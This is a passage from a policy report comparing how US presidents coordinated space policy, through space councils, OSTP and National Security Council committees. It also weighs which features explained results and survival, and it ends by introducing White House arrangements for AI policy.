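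The council's proposal on activities that no agency regulated, such as satellite repair, went less well. A 1967 treaty obliges the government to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. In September 2022 Harris asked for a plan within 180 days, but the White House did not publish one until December 2023. The plan would have divided the work between Commerce and Transportation, with Transportation responsible for activities that carry people.

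The plan needed a law, and Congress did not pass one. A House committee had already approved a rival bill that gave Commerce the leading role, and some companies disliked the prospect of dealing with two regulators. The council had spent more than a year finding terms that suited the departments, but those terms suited Congress and the companies less well. Agreement among departments achieves little when Congress has to decide, and the staff might have done better to negotiate with the committee earlier.

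The gap remained after the council closed. In 2026 Commerce proposed a central certification for new kinds of space missions. In *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, Swope (2026) argues that the certification may increase uncertainty for companies, although it is meant to reduce it.

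### Advice from companies with a stake in the answer

The council's policies affected satellite operators, and the Users' Advisory Group gave some operators a formal way to influence those policies. The group may never have met before 2018. Under Pence, it included astronauts, academics, politicians and retired officers, and it had met five times by the end of 2020. One member, Pete Worden, had worked on the council's staff under Quayle.

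At least ten of the first members ran space companies, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, SpaceX and Blue Origin. Two more led industry associations. They knew which rules delayed launches and which parts were hard to buy, and a staff of seven could not have learned this alone. They also stood to gain from the policies under discussion. In 2019 the council recommended a faster return to the Moon, and a year later NASA gave lander contracts to SpaceX and Blue Origin, among others.

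NASA chose the contractors through its own procurement process, and there is no evidence that the group influenced the choice. A likelier problem is that executives who compete for contracts still share an interest in larger space budgets and lighter regulation, so advice they all agree on can look neutral when it isn't. Taxpayers, who pay for the programme, and people who bear its risks, such as astronomers whose observations satellites disrupt, have less say in a group like this.

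Harris's group, named in December 2022, had a wider membership that included a climate scientist, an ethicist and a middle-school teacher, but companies still held many of the seats. One member was the American head of Astroscale, a satellite-servicing company whose business depended on how the government authorised new activities. Another was a co-founder of Slingshot Aerospace, which sells satellite-tracking services and so had a commercial interest in what TraCSS would provide for free.

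Excluding such people would have deprived the council of the advice it most needed on these subjects. A better safeguard is to publish each member's recommendations and what the member's company would gain from them, and to have the council's staff check the advice against sources without a financial interest. The staff would need time and expertise to do this, but the council had so few staff that they depended on the companies for much of their information.

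The group's influence is hard to judge. The National Space Council credits it with "valuable input" but does not tie that input to a particular directive. The industry's most visible success came outside the group, when its associations lobbied Congress in 2025 to save TraCSS. The council had no staff by then, so an advisory group would have had no one to advise.

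## How space policy was coordinated without a council

Between the end of the 1958 council in 1973 and December 2026, the United States had a working space council for less than twelve years. Other parts of the White House coordinated space policy for most of the remaining time, and their record can be compared with that of the councils Quayle, Pence and Harris chaired. The comparison is rough because presidents chose how to coordinate space policy. A president who cares about space is probably more likely both to want a council and to act on advice about space, so a council may look more effective than it is. Also, nobody was responsible for coordinating space policy from 1973 to about 1977 or for most of 2025. Problems in those years could have come from the lack of any coordinator, not specifically the lack of a council.

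### Reagan's Senior Interagency Group for Space

In 1982 President Reagan gave the job of coordinating space policy to the Senior Interagency Group for Space, a committee under the National Security Council. Vedda lists eight voting members. The National Security Council chaired the group, and the other members were the departments of Defense, State, Commerce and Transportation, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and NASA. OSTP and the budget office took part without a vote.

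The members did not run their agencies and could not make decisions for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics similarly said that senior officials rarely took part and sent subordinates who lacked the authority to negotiate or commit to anything. Such officials can only defend their agency's existing view and report back, so the same dispute is likely to return at the next meeting. Vedda describes many turf battles and few results.

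When the group did agree, the National Security Council could change or discard its paper before Reagan saw it. That gave members another reason not to compromise, since an agency might make a concession and then lose what it had gained in return.

A separate working group under another White House body, the Economic Policy Council, handled commercial space. Brian Dailey, the last head of Quayle's council staff, told Congress in 1993 that coordination between the two was "haphazard at best". Dailey was not neutral, since he was defending the body that had replaced Reagan's group, but the two committees did cover overlapping subjects.

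### Clinton's science office

After the Space Council stopped work in 1993, President Clinton relied mainly on OSTP to coordinate space policy, though the office's legal mandate barely mentions space. The 1976 law that created OSTP lists thirteen goals on which its director advises the president. The last is "advancing the exploration and peaceful uses of outer space". The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not explicitly include coordinating civilian and military programmes.

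OSTP split space policy between its associate director for technology, who handled civilian space, and its associate director for national security. Two or three staff members had specific space duties for most of Clinton's eight years, according to The Space Review, and they worked mostly on civilian matters. The National Science and Technology Council, which had formally taken over the Space Council's duties, had standing committees on other fields but none on space.

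This small operation still produced several policy statements. OSTP coordinated a new national space policy, which the National Science and Technology Council and the National Security Council issued jointly in September 1996. Vice President Al Gore, who knew space policy from his years in Congress, was influential even though he had no council to chair. The Space Review credits him and his staff with a large part in bringing Russia into the space station programme. This continued the official cooperation with Russia that the Space Council's staff had started in 1992.

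Logsdon argues in The Space Review that giving OSTP the lead probably encouraged officials to treat space as a matter of research and development. He also considers OSTP one of the less influential White House offices. The president's closest advisers thought a space question less important when it came through OSTP than they would have if it had reached them as a national security question.

### George W. Bush's ladder of committees

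President George W. Bush moved the lead back to the National Security Council in 2002. A new policy had to pass through these stages:

1. The National Security Council's director for space policy led a working group of mid-level agency officials and OSTP staff, which wrote the draft.
2. The Space Policy Coordinating Committee, whose members were mostly assistant secretaries, reviewed it.
3. The Deputies Committee, made up of the agencies' second-ranking officials, considered it next.
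4. The Principals Committee, made up of the agency heads, had to approve it.
5. The national security adviser reviewed the result and decided when and how to present it to the president.

Vedda says the national space policy that Bush signed in August 2006 took three years to write. The Space Review puts it at more than four years, counting from the start of Bush's space policy review in June 2002. The longer figure probably includes other work, because the same committee handled separate directives on remote sensing, navigation, launch and exploration.

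For much of that time, more than twenty officials met every week. Each represented between a few and a few dozen colleagues who were also contributing to the document, so hundreds of people may have been involved. Nobody in the meetings could settle a dispute between two agencies. The agencies' senior officials could, but they stayed largely out of the process until the last stages, so they missed the early debate and were poorly placed to step in when the drafting stalled. Even at the end, the deputies and principals often worked by email, which is poorly suited to negotiation.

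The White House had few people to advance the draft. Apart from budget staff, only three officials in the Executive Office were responsible for space, one at the National Security Council and two at OSTP. The Space Review adds that under Bush the agencies had more power than the National Security Council, and that their disagreements slowed the review.

The ladder's advantage was that almost every office with a stake in the policy could comment on it. This might have been worth the wait if later presidents had wanted to keep the resulting policy, but President Obama replaced it in less than four years.

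### Obama's early success and later delays

Obama pledged during his campaign to revive the council, and in February 2009 his science adviser, John Holdren, told a Senate committee, "I have no doubt that it is going to happen." Members of Obama's transition team had already argued about whether to do so. Supporters thought a council could bring civil, commercial and military space policy together, but the team was trying to keep staff numbers down, according to Vedda, and left the work with the National Security Council.

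The Commerce Department later claimed on its website that a "strengthened interagency process" had "met the intent" of the promise. The administration was judging its own broken pledge, and the process was not very different from Bush's. Obama renamed the coordinating committee the Space Interagency Policy Committee, and Bush's last director for space policy stayed for almost two years. In NASA Watch's *Is The National Space Council Going Away?*, Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation says the National Security Council led on security matters and OSTP led on civil and commercial ones.

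At first these committees worked much faster than they had for Bush. Obama issued a national space policy in June 2010, 17 months after taking office, and by then the administration had also reassessed NASA's plans for human spaceflight. The committee structure had hardly changed, so it alone cannot explain why the 2006 policy took so long. Obama's early attention to space is a more likely reason for the difference, and an experienced director may have helped.

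The pace did not last. Obama did not replace the 2004 space transportation policy until November 2013, almost five years into his presidency, though rumours of a new policy's release had circulated a year earlier. SpacePolicyOnline, in *White House Releases Updated Space Transportation Policy*, found no clear reason for the delay and suggested that the White House might not have given the policy priority. The administration also intended to update the policy on commercial satellites that photograph the Earth, but never finished. The Space Review likewise finds that other issues took priority after 2010 and that space had difficulty getting top-level attention.

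### The science adviser's deadlines

While nobody was coordinating space policy in 2025, The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2025* (2025) complained of top-down and often contradictory directives in place of the usual long discussion among agencies. That December, President Trump gave the job of coordination to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in an order that also set deadlines. The table shows the order's main tasks for the two White House advisers. The order also gave tasks to Commerce, NASA and the State Department.

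| Due in 2026 | Official | Task | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February (60 days) | Science adviser | Guidance on a national programme for nuclear power in space | OSTP issued it on 14 April, eight weeks late |
| 18 March (90 days) | Science adviser | A single submission to the president with NASA's exploration plan, reviews of troubled programmes and a report on gaps in missile defence | NASA presented its plans in public on 24 March; the submission itself was for the president |
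| 17 April (120 days) | Science adviser | Proposed changes to the 2013 space transportation policy | OSTP missed the date; Trump signed the finished policy on 20 August |
| 16 June (180 days) | National security adviser | A space security strategy, and a plan for the satellites and other systems to support it | No public release is apparent; both could be classified |

Kratsios missed two of his three deadlines, and it is unclear whether he met the other. At its March event, NASA (2026) outlined how it was carrying out the policy, but that does not show when the president received the full submission.

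The nuclear guidance was late but fairly specific. SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative* reports that OSTP gave NASA 30 days to start developing a reactor, with a version for the Moon ready for launch by 2030. The Pentagon was to aim for its own reactor in space by 2031, if it had the money, but in the first year it had to contribute any available funds for space nuclear power to NASA's project. OSTP thus decided which agency would go first, though it could not ensure that the Pentagon had money to contribute.

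An eight-week delay is short for this field. At the initiative's launch, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the United States had spent more than $20 billion on dozens of space nuclear projects and flown only one, in 1965. The Space Council had not solved this problem. Trump issued a space nuclear strategy in December 2020, when the council was active, but his second administration cancelled a joint NASA and Pentagon project to test a nuclear rocket.

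In March 2026, Charlie Powell, the OSTP official responsible for space, described Kratsios as a "convener" and said his office tried to be "good advocates" for each agency's interests, according to ISS Tracker's *OSTP taking on space policy coordination work*. This approach may help OSTP avoid the resentment that Quayle's staff caused at NASA, but it leaves open who decides when the agencies' interests conflict. OSTP has no more power to command the agencies than the councils had.

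Trump also raised the rank of the Commerce Department's space office without a council. His 2018 directive had failed to do so, even though he had a council then. He tried again in August 2025 without one, and by March 2026 the office reported directly to the commerce secretary, according to its acting director. A clear order from the president seems to have been enough, though the secretary's interest in space probably helped.

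### The transportation policies of 2013 and 2026

Trump's order set an April deadline for proposing changes to the transportation policy but no deadline for issuing them, so OSTP's delay should not be measured from April to August. Aspen Pflughoeft of Aerospace America reported that Powell said after the deadline that the work was "a month or so behind". Trump signed the changes eight months after his order. In that time, OSTP asked senior and technical staff at the agencies what it would take to reach 1,000 launches a year, including which rules held launches back and where launch sites had put off maintenance.

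The central aim of both policies is that the country should always be able to launch what it needs to, which officials call assured access to space. Both also favour private companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) already promised that the government would use commercial launch services to help meet its needs. But Obama also directed NASA to build its own heavy rocket and crew vehicles, and Trump dropped that instruction in favour of commercial rockets and vehicles, according to Payload's *White House Wants 1,000 Annual Launches and Reentries by 2030* (2026).

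Payload also finds that airspace and radio frequencies appear for the first time in the 2026 policy. The Transportation Department has to fit launches into its plans for modernising air traffic control, while Commerce and the Federal Communications Commission have to make sure rockets have the frequencies they need. The Pentagon has to study what prevents launches within 48 hours of an urgent need. Trump treats the return of spacecraft to Earth as a matter of infrastructure, whereas earlier policy left it mainly to licensing.

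These additions reflect how much the industry had grown. The United States had 19 launches in 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Policy Sets Goal of Supporting 1,000 Rocket Launches a Year* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases New Space Transportation Policy* counts 176 attempts to reach orbit from American soil in 2025. Trump wants launch sites to be able to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030.

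The target is for capacity, so the government could meet it even if companies launched less often. It still requires a lot of construction in four years. The White House's published memorandum has no cost estimate, and all the work depends on money from Congress. The Space Council made a similar mistake in 2019, when it set a date for a Moon landing before NASA had a costed plan, and having OSTP in charge did not prevent the White House from repeating it.

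Agencies acted quickly after Trump signed the policy. *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration asked for public comments on new launch sites and flight corridors five days later. *The Golden Age of Space Transportation Is Here* (2026), by the law firm Hunton, adds two more steps from the same few days, a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on launch frequencies and a pilot programme to authorise new kinds of space missions. Officials must have prepared much of this while they were still working on the policy, which suggests that the agencies were talking to each other.

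It is too early to judge the larger tasks. Only one of those with deadlines, the search for federal land for a new reentry site, had come due by early December 2026, and most of the others are due in February 2027. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Pushes for Commercial Space Model to Power Lunar Expansion*, Scott Pace, who ran Pence's council staff, said the issue for space now was implementation, because the policy direction was "pretty clear".

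If a foreign operator wants to launch or land a spacecraft in the United States for commercial purposes, the science adviser and the national security adviser have 60 days to make a recommendation to the president. Trump did not specify what happens if they disagree, which may be a weakness. A council could have discussed such a case with both advisers present, but the president would still have had to settle any dispute.

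### Did the lack of a council slow or weaken decisions?

Doing without a council does not appear to have slowed major policies. Clinton took about three years and eight months to issue a national space policy, Bush more than five and a half years, and Obama one year and five months. Trump had a council in his first term and took almost four years. The fastest and the slowest of these policies both came from committees under the National Security Council.

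The transportation policy is further evidence of this. The 2013 version stayed in force for almost thirteen years, and a council was active for more than half of that time. The White House's *National Space Policy* of December 2020 listed it among the directives the administration still supported. Neither Pence's council nor Harris's replaced it, but OSTP did in its first year in charge. Delays occurred both with and without a council. OSTP took about four months on guidance due in two, and Harris, who had asked for a plan within 180 days, waited fifteen months for the White House to publish it.

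There is a stronger case that a council lets the White House handle more work at once. Pence's council produced seven directives and a national policy in three and a half years, while Bush's committees produced four directives and a national policy in eight. Obama's committees never finished their satellite-imaging policy, whereas the Space Council's second directive led to a new imaging rule within two years. A staff of seven, with others on loan, can follow more subjects than the two or three people who usually worked on space elsewhere in the White House. Presidential interest may explain part of the difference, since Trump wanted these directives and used the council to get them.

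It is harder to tell whether decisions were weaker without a council. In 2025, when there was no coordinator, the administration tried to end the satellite-tracking system that Trump had ordered. But it proposed another deep cut to the system for fiscal 2027, after OSTP had taken over coordination, so having a coordinator did not resolve the contradiction. A council might have added little on military space, because Quayle's had almost no influence there.

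Without a council, outsiders see less of the process. Pence and Harris held public council meetings with the responsible officials, while the public learned of OSTP's delays largely from Powell's remarks at conferences. If agencies have blocked or weakened a proposal since December 2025, the public may not know.

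## Which features explain results and survival

Since 1958, presidents have coordinated space policy in enough different ways to test the usual explanations of why some bodies got results and why some lasted. Logsdon reviewed the arrangements up to 2016 in The Space Review and concluded that no single way of organising the presidency for space was best. That may be true of whole structures, but some of their features seem to have mattered more than others.

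### Thirteen periods compared

The table below relies mainly on the histories by the Congressional Research Service, Vedda and The Space Review for the years up to 2016. Its ratings follow these rules:

- Presidential interest is high if the president repeatedly put space questions to the body or acted in person on its advice. It is moderate if he did so for a time or on a few subjects, and low if he rarely did.
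- Staff means people who worked mainly on space for the body, including those on loan.
- Influence on budgets is strong if Congress paid for most of what the president requested on the body's advice, partial if it paid for some, and weak if it paid for little.
- An outside shock is an event outside the White House that historians or officials connect with a space decision of the period.
- The main result is a change in what agencies did or, failing that, a policy the president issued.
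- Fate is what the same president or the next one did with the body.

| Period and body | Presidential interest | Legal basis | Chair or lead | Staff | Influence on budgets | Outside shock | Main result | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–January 1961, 1958 council | Low | Law | President | One official on loan | None clear | Sputnik | None clear | Kennedy kept and changed it |
| 1961–1963, 1958 council | High in 1961, then moderate | Law | Vice president | 7 in mid-1961, 29 by end of 1962 | Strong in 1961 | Gagarin's flight | Moon landing goal, satellite communications law | Johnson kept it but often bypassed it |
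| 1963–1973, 1958 council | Low | Law | Vice president, with a gap | Uncertain | None clear | None | Reports to the president | Nixon closed it |
| 1973–1982, no body, then OSTP | Not rated | None, then OSTP's 1976 law | None, then science adviser | Uncertain | Not rated | None | Too little evidence | Reagan moved the work |
| 1982–1989, Senior Interagency Group | Moderate | Presidential directive | National security adviser | Uncertain | None clear | Challenger accident | Few, according to critics | Bush replaced it |
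| 1989–1993, Space Council | High | Law and order | Vice president | Up to 7 of its own, plus loans | Weak | Soviet collapse | New NASA head, cooperation with Russia | Clinton let it lapse |
| 1993–2001, OSTP | Moderate | OSTP's 1976 law | Science adviser | 2 or 3 | None clear | None | 1996 space policy | Bush moved the work |
| 2001–2009, coordinating committee | Moderate | Presidential directive | National Security Council staff | 3 | None clear | Columbia accident | Four directives, 2006 space policy | Obama kept and renamed it |
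| 2009–2017, interagency committee | Moderate, mostly early | Presidential directive | National Security Council staff | A few | Slow | None | 2010 space policy | Trump replaced it |
| 2017–2021, Space Council | High | Law and order | Vice president | Up to 7 of its own, plus loans | Partial | None | Seven directives, new licensing rules | Biden kept it |
| 2021–2025, Space Council | Moderate | Law and order | Vice president | Up to 7 of its own | Partial | Russian anti-satellite test | US commitment not to conduct such tests | Trump left it empty |
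| January–December 2025, no working council | Low | Law and order | Vice president, on paper | None | None | None | None | Trump closed it |
| December 2025–December 2026, OSTP | High | Order and OSTP's 1976 law | Science adviser | Uncertain | None yet | None | 2026 transportation policy | Still in place |

The ratings for presidential interest and main result are bound to match to some extent, which is a weakness of the ratings. A president who signs a policy on a body's advice counts as interested, and the same policy may also count as the body's main result.

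### Protection by law

A statute did not reliably protect a council, since the two that Congress established did not consistently outlast the committees that presidents set up on their own. Clinton stopped using the Space Council within weeks of taking office, although Congress had established it by law. Obama kept George W. Bush's space committee, which had no statute, and changed little more than its name.

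Congress had written the Space Council into several laws, but this made no difference while the council was dormant. In 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. Code still set the pay of the executive secretary, a post nobody had held for more than twenty years. A 1990 law on climate research still directed officials to consult the council "when appropriate".

The law did make the council easier to bring back. Trump needed only a signature in 2017, while replacing the 1958 council had taken a new act of Congress. But the three presidents before him had the same option and did not use it.

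A council's survival depends more on what the law requires than on whether it has a law behind it. When Biden took office in 2021, The Space Review considered the council's future less certain than that of the Space Force, which only Congress could undo. The council also had a statute, but it let a president do without staff or meetings, while the Space Force had thousands of personnel and a budget. The comparison is limited because people would immediately miss the work of a military service, but usually not that of a coordinating council.

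### The vice president as chair

Several of the best results came under a vice president. Johnson prepared the Moon decision, Quayle helped replace the head of NASA, and Pence's council produced the directives on licensing and satellite tracking. But Humphrey had little effect on space policy as vice president, and Vance has been the legal chair since January 2025 without a council to lead.

Kennedy's council provides the clearest test of which features mattered. Between the spring of 1961 and the end of 1962, it kept the same president, chair and law, and its staff grew about fourfold, yet its influence fell. Because Johnson's title stayed the same, it cannot explain both the council's early success and its later decline.

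Logsdon told Scientific American in 2017 that the revived council could make a difference "as long as Trump has Pence's back" and Pence put a lot of emphasis on the job. He said this before the council had done anything, so he could not have fitted his explanation to the outcome. The directives that followed are consistent with his explanation, but one correct forecast is only modest evidence for it.

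Having the vice president as chair does not help a council survive, either. The chair leaves office with the president, and the next vice president may not want the job. Harris took over a working council from Pence, but Vance did not take one over from her.

### Dedicated staff

Staff size seems to affect how much a body can produce, but much less whether agencies follow its advice. Pence's staff produced more policies in less time than the three officials who handled space under George W. Bush. But the 1958 council had seven people when it helped prepare the Moon decision, and Quayle's energetic staff could not get NASA to design the programme they wanted.

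According to Logsdon, only one official worked on space for most of the time that the National Security Council led on it. That official spent most of their time on short-term problems and had little opportunity to think about strategy. Logsdon's proposed space office would have enlarged that staff, so he and supporters of a space council disagreed mainly about where to put the staff.

The kind of staff also matters. Vedda advises a council to have enough experts of its own and to build a good relationship with the budget office's space specialists. This advice applies to the directives that lacked money after 2017, but following it would not have saved the Space Exploration Initiative, which Congress refused to fund.

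No president has kept a space council because it had a capable staff. A separate staff may even make a council more vulnerable, since a president who wants a smaller White House can close the council without dismissing anyone he relies on daily.

### Crises

On this view, events create the demand for a decision, and whichever body is coordinating at the time gets the credit. The history of the 1958 council supports this. Congress created it the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Moon decision came six weeks after Gagarin's flight. In 2021 Russia blew up a satellite in a test, and five months later Harris announced that the United States would not conduct such tests.

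A crisis can also lead to decisions without a council. The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, and within a year George W. Bush had set new exploration goals for NASA through his committees. After the Soviet collapse, Gore helped arrange Russia's entry into the space station programme when the Space Council was already dormant.

But the timing in 1961 does not support the strongest version of this argument. On 10 April, two days before Gagarin flew, Kennedy told Congress that he wanted to use the council. The flight explains why he wanted a bold project so soon, but he had already decided to give Johnson a role in space. Without Johnson's meetings, Kennedy could probably have got a plan from NASA and the budget office, though perhaps not with leading senators already on his side.

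The 1962 law on communications satellites, the new licensing rules of 2020 and the transportation policy of 2026 came about without a crisis. All three concerned a growing industry that needed decisions from several agencies, so routine pressure from companies can be enough to produce results.

Crises are also poor predictors of whether a council will survive. The 1958 council had the most influence in the weeks after Gagarin's flight, but it began to lose that influence within about a year.

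### Changes of president

Presidents have sometimes kept the arrangement for coordinating space policy that they inherited from the other party. Since 1958, the presidency has passed to the other party nine times while some body was coordinating space policy. The new president kept the arrangement after the changes of 1961, 1969, 2009 and 2021, and replaced or dropped it after those of 1981, 1993, 2001, 2017 and 2025.

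Four of the nine arrangements survived, which is close to what a coin toss would give. But Kennedy changed the 1958 council's chair and Obama renamed George W. Bush's committee, and if these count as replacements, only two survived. Rivalry between parties cannot fully explain why presidents replaced these bodies, because the first President Bush replaced one he inherited from Reagan, a fellow Republican he had served as vice president.

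Trump's record fits even less well. He revived the council in 2017 with his first space order, then closed it with an order in December 2025, as SpacePolicyOnline noted when he signed the later order.

Presidents' wish to shrink the White House fits more of the cases, including the closures under Nixon and Clinton, Obama's decision against a revival and, reportedly, Trump's neglect of the council in 2025. But closing such a small council saves almost nothing, so this wish is probably decisive only when the president sees little use for it.

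### What the president wanted

Presidential interest fits the results better than any of these five explanations. Interest was high during the Moon decision, the change of leadership at NASA, the seven directives and the 2026 transportation policy. It also tends to be greatest early on, which may explain why the successes Vedda names, in April and May 1961 and the second quarter of 1989, came when the councils had just begun their work. Obama's committee likewise produced its main policy within 18 months and then slowed down.

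Interest was not enough, however, as the failures of the Space Exploration Initiative and the 2024 target for a Moon landing show. The proposals that worked were those that agencies could carry out under their existing powers or that Congress was willing to fund.

A president's interest in space does not protect a space council either. Trump issued major space orders in both terms but used the council only in the first. A president who cares about space needs someone to organise the decisions, but he may prefer to use an adviser he already works with.

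### Four offices outside space

These findings could depend on something specific to space, such as how few voters care about it. Four other White House bodies provide a rough check.

Congress established the National Security Council in 1947, and every president since has used it in some form. Marco Rubio was the national security adviser on 10 November 2026, according to *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list by the health policy research organisation KFF. He was also secretary of state. Holding both jobs gives him excellent access to Trump, but the Pentagon has reason to doubt his neutrality in a dispute with the State Department, because he runs the State Department.

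The National Security Council probably lasted when the Space Council did not because military operations, intelligence and diplomacy constantly require decisions from the president, who needs people to prepare them. Most space questions can wait, or a president can leave them to the agencies. Both councils have statutes, so having a law cannot explain the difference.

Clinton created the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy, by executive order rather than by statute in January 1993. At about the same time, he let the Space Council lapse, although it had a statute. Any later president could have abolished the economic council by executive order, but all of them kept it. Trump's December 2025 order closing the Space Council even gave the economic council's director, as assistant to the president for economic policy, a role in coordinating policy on radio frequencies.

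This contrast is strong evidence that a council does not need a law to survive. It is weaker evidence about which design is best, because Clinton had campaigned on the economy and no president can avoid that subject. A space council set up the same way might still have closed.

Two newer offices are established in law, and Trump has treated them differently. A 2021 law created the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy, and requires the Senate to confirm its head. Trump chose Sean Cairncross to lead the office, and the Senate confirmed him in August 2025. The office therefore survived its first transfer to a president of the other party, from Biden to Trump, though Cairncross's confirmation does not show that agencies follow its advice.

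The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy fared worse. Congress founded it in 2022 after the failures of the Covid-19 response. Brenda Goodman of CNN reported in March 2025 that its staff had once numbered about 20 and would soon be down to one. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office had at most 15 staff in 2024 and was empty from mid-2025, after the official Trump had appointed to lead it resigned. Think Global Health, a health policy publication, said that summer that the office had had no director since the inauguration. The accounts differ on whether that official counted as its director, but agree that the office had stopped functioning.

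In July 2026, during several disease outbreaks, the White House brought in Sara Brenner on loan from the health department to run the pandemic office, where she had no staff. On 30 November the administration made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (ABC News, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*, 2026). The White House does not appear to have announced a successor, so in early December 2026 the office may again have nobody working in it.

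This is the closest parallel to the Space Council. In both cases, a president could satisfy the statute with an empty office, and other White House bodies took over the work. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. Biden's staff had also left the National Security Council a playbook for outbreaks, so some of the office's work continued, though former officials were unsure whether anyone followed the playbook.

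The harm from losing the staff is clearer in one policy. In 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to issue new guidelines on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and set deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. About a year later OSTP had not released the guidelines. A former official blamed turnover among the people responsible at OSTP and the National Security Council. The official was anonymous and critical of the administration, but the missed deadlines are documented, and OSTP has missed space policy deadlines too.

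Senate confirmation may be one reason the cyber office kept a director and the pandemic office did not. A confirmed official has a public standing that someone on loan lacks, and senators who vote on a nominee may expect the post to matter. But a president can also leave a post that requires confirmation vacant. Trump's attitude to the two subjects explains the difference at least as well, since his spokesperson was still criticising Biden's lockdowns and vaccine mandates in 2026. KFF also lists the head of the White House AIDS office and the coordinator for global health security as vacant posts, which suggests that the administration gives health coordination in general a low priority.

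The four offices support the view that a coordinating body lasts when a president regularly needs its work. They also suggest that later presidents may not use an office that Congress created in response to a crisis. The pandemic office, for example, was empty less than three years after Congress founded it.

### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Government Performance Management* (2023) recommends that agencies working together define common outcomes, ensure accountability, bridge differences of culture, identify and sustain leadership, clarify roles, include the relevant participants, share resources and information, and put agreements in writing. To check and update an earlier list, GAO staff reviewed academic studies and interviewed nine specialists and six senior officials with experience of such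 work. They took examples from 58 GAO reports.

The list includes neither a statute nor a chair with a particular title. GAO's staff note that agencies can collaborate effectively through informal groups, without a law or presidential order. But they also found that leaders with a direct relationship to the president, Congress or other senior officials were better able to influence agencies. This supports the finding that Kennedy's backing of Johnson mattered more than Johnson's office. GAO's inclusion of Congress is also useful, because Quayle had the president's support and still failed when legislators refused to pay.

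Other items on GAO's list match particular failures in space policy. GAO advises including people who can make commitments for their agencies, which members of Reagan's interagency group could not do. It also stresses trust between organisations with different cultures, which Quayle's staff never established with NASA. Its specialists recommend early successes to build momentum. The Space Council had an early success in 1989 with Landsat and the National Aerospace Plane, but the larger Space Exploration Initiative soon took attention away from other policies, according to Vedda.

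One of GAO's examples suggests how the transfer of satellite tracking might have gone better. When the Department of Agriculture was taking over an animal disease laboratory from the Department of Homeland Security, it judged its own managers partly on whether the transfer succeeded. It also began a single schedule linking all the steps. GAO found the work on track in 2020. Similar standards might have reduced delays inside the Pentagon and Commerce, though they could not have prevented the White House from proposing to cut Commerce's funds.

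GAO's staff also warn that changes of leadership can weaken a joint effort, and say that written agreements provide consistency when leaders change. In May and June 2025 they discussed this problem with former budget office officials, former leaders of joint projects and outside specialists. The participants had worked on or studied the four-year goals that the budget office sets for several agencies at once. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) reports that goals for improving customer service lasted through several administrations and tended to gain momentum. But participants complained of uneven attention from leaders and too little staff and money. One suggestion was to manage such goals inside the agencies, where the work would depend less on the White House.

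Like the Moon programme, the customer service goals continued under new presidents. GAO's staff advise that a group may need to stop work once it has achieved its purpose, so closing a council is not always a failure.

GAO's list is independent of the arguments about space councils, which makes the agreement between them more convincing. But the list is based largely on the opinions of experienced people and on selected examples. GAO did not rank the eight practices or count how often groups followed all of them and still failed. It also states in the 2026 report that it does not necessarily endorse the suggestions it includes.

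### Limits of the evidence

Thirteen periods is a small sample for testing this many explanations, and only five had an active council at any point. The features also tend to occur together. Presidents interested in space often appointed an active chair, allowed a larger staff and asked for more money, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Conditions also changed as many more agencies and companies became involved in space.

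Many of the judgments about the councils come from people who took part in them. Welsh, Albrecht, Dailey and Pace all ran council staffs, and Dailey told Congress that the policy process he had managed "served the U.S space program well". Logsdon is more critical of the same council and writes in The Space Review that its staff alienated most executive agencies. But he was partly an insider too, as a member of the advisory board that Quayle set up in 1992, and he calls the board's three reports "insightful".

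Politicians have sometimes remembered the councils as stronger than they were. Obama's 2008 campaign statement greatly overstated the 1958 council's role by claiming that it "oversaw the entire space arena for four Presidents". Anyone who relied on that description would have expected far too much from a revival.

The most reliable comparisons are between choices made by the same president. Kennedy's council lost influence between 1961 and 1962 although its law and chair stayed the same, and Clinton treated his economic council and the Space Council differently in the same month. These cases rule out some explanations, mainly that a statute or a vice president as chair is enough to sustain a council, but they cannot show that a design that suited Kennedy or Clinton would suit another president.

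## Who coordinates AI policy in the White House

Congress has established one White House office for AI, which focuses mainly on research. Presidents have made their own arrangements for the safety and security of frontier AI. Joe Biden used a council, Donald Trump relied on a part-time adviser early in his second term, and the temporary Super Intelligence Force has had the role since October 2026. The government also tests some frontier models before release, but only if their developers agree.

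### A research office and a council nobody created

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the director of OSTP to set up a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office and appoint its head. Congress passed the act as part of a defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, but both chambers overrode him and it became law on 1 January 2021. OSTP opened the office eleven days later under Lynne Parker, a computer scientist. The office remained in place when the presidency changed parties later that month, and Parker stayed until August 2022.

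This office has stronger legal protection than the Space Council because it "shall have sufficient staff", including people on loan from agencies, while the Council "may" employ a staff. However, Congress left the White House to decide how many are sufficient. The office's work is also much narrower than the Council's. It supports a committee of agencies that plan AI research and training, and acts as a point of contact on federal AI programmes. It has no power over AI companies, and its head is not among the officials Trump named to lead the 2026 task force. The initiative it serves expires in January 2031.

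In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of experts chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report of March 2021, the commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president. An assistant to the president, more senior than the Space Council's executive secretary, would have run it day to day. The commission argued that the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP each handled part of technology policy but that nobody was responsible for combining the parts.

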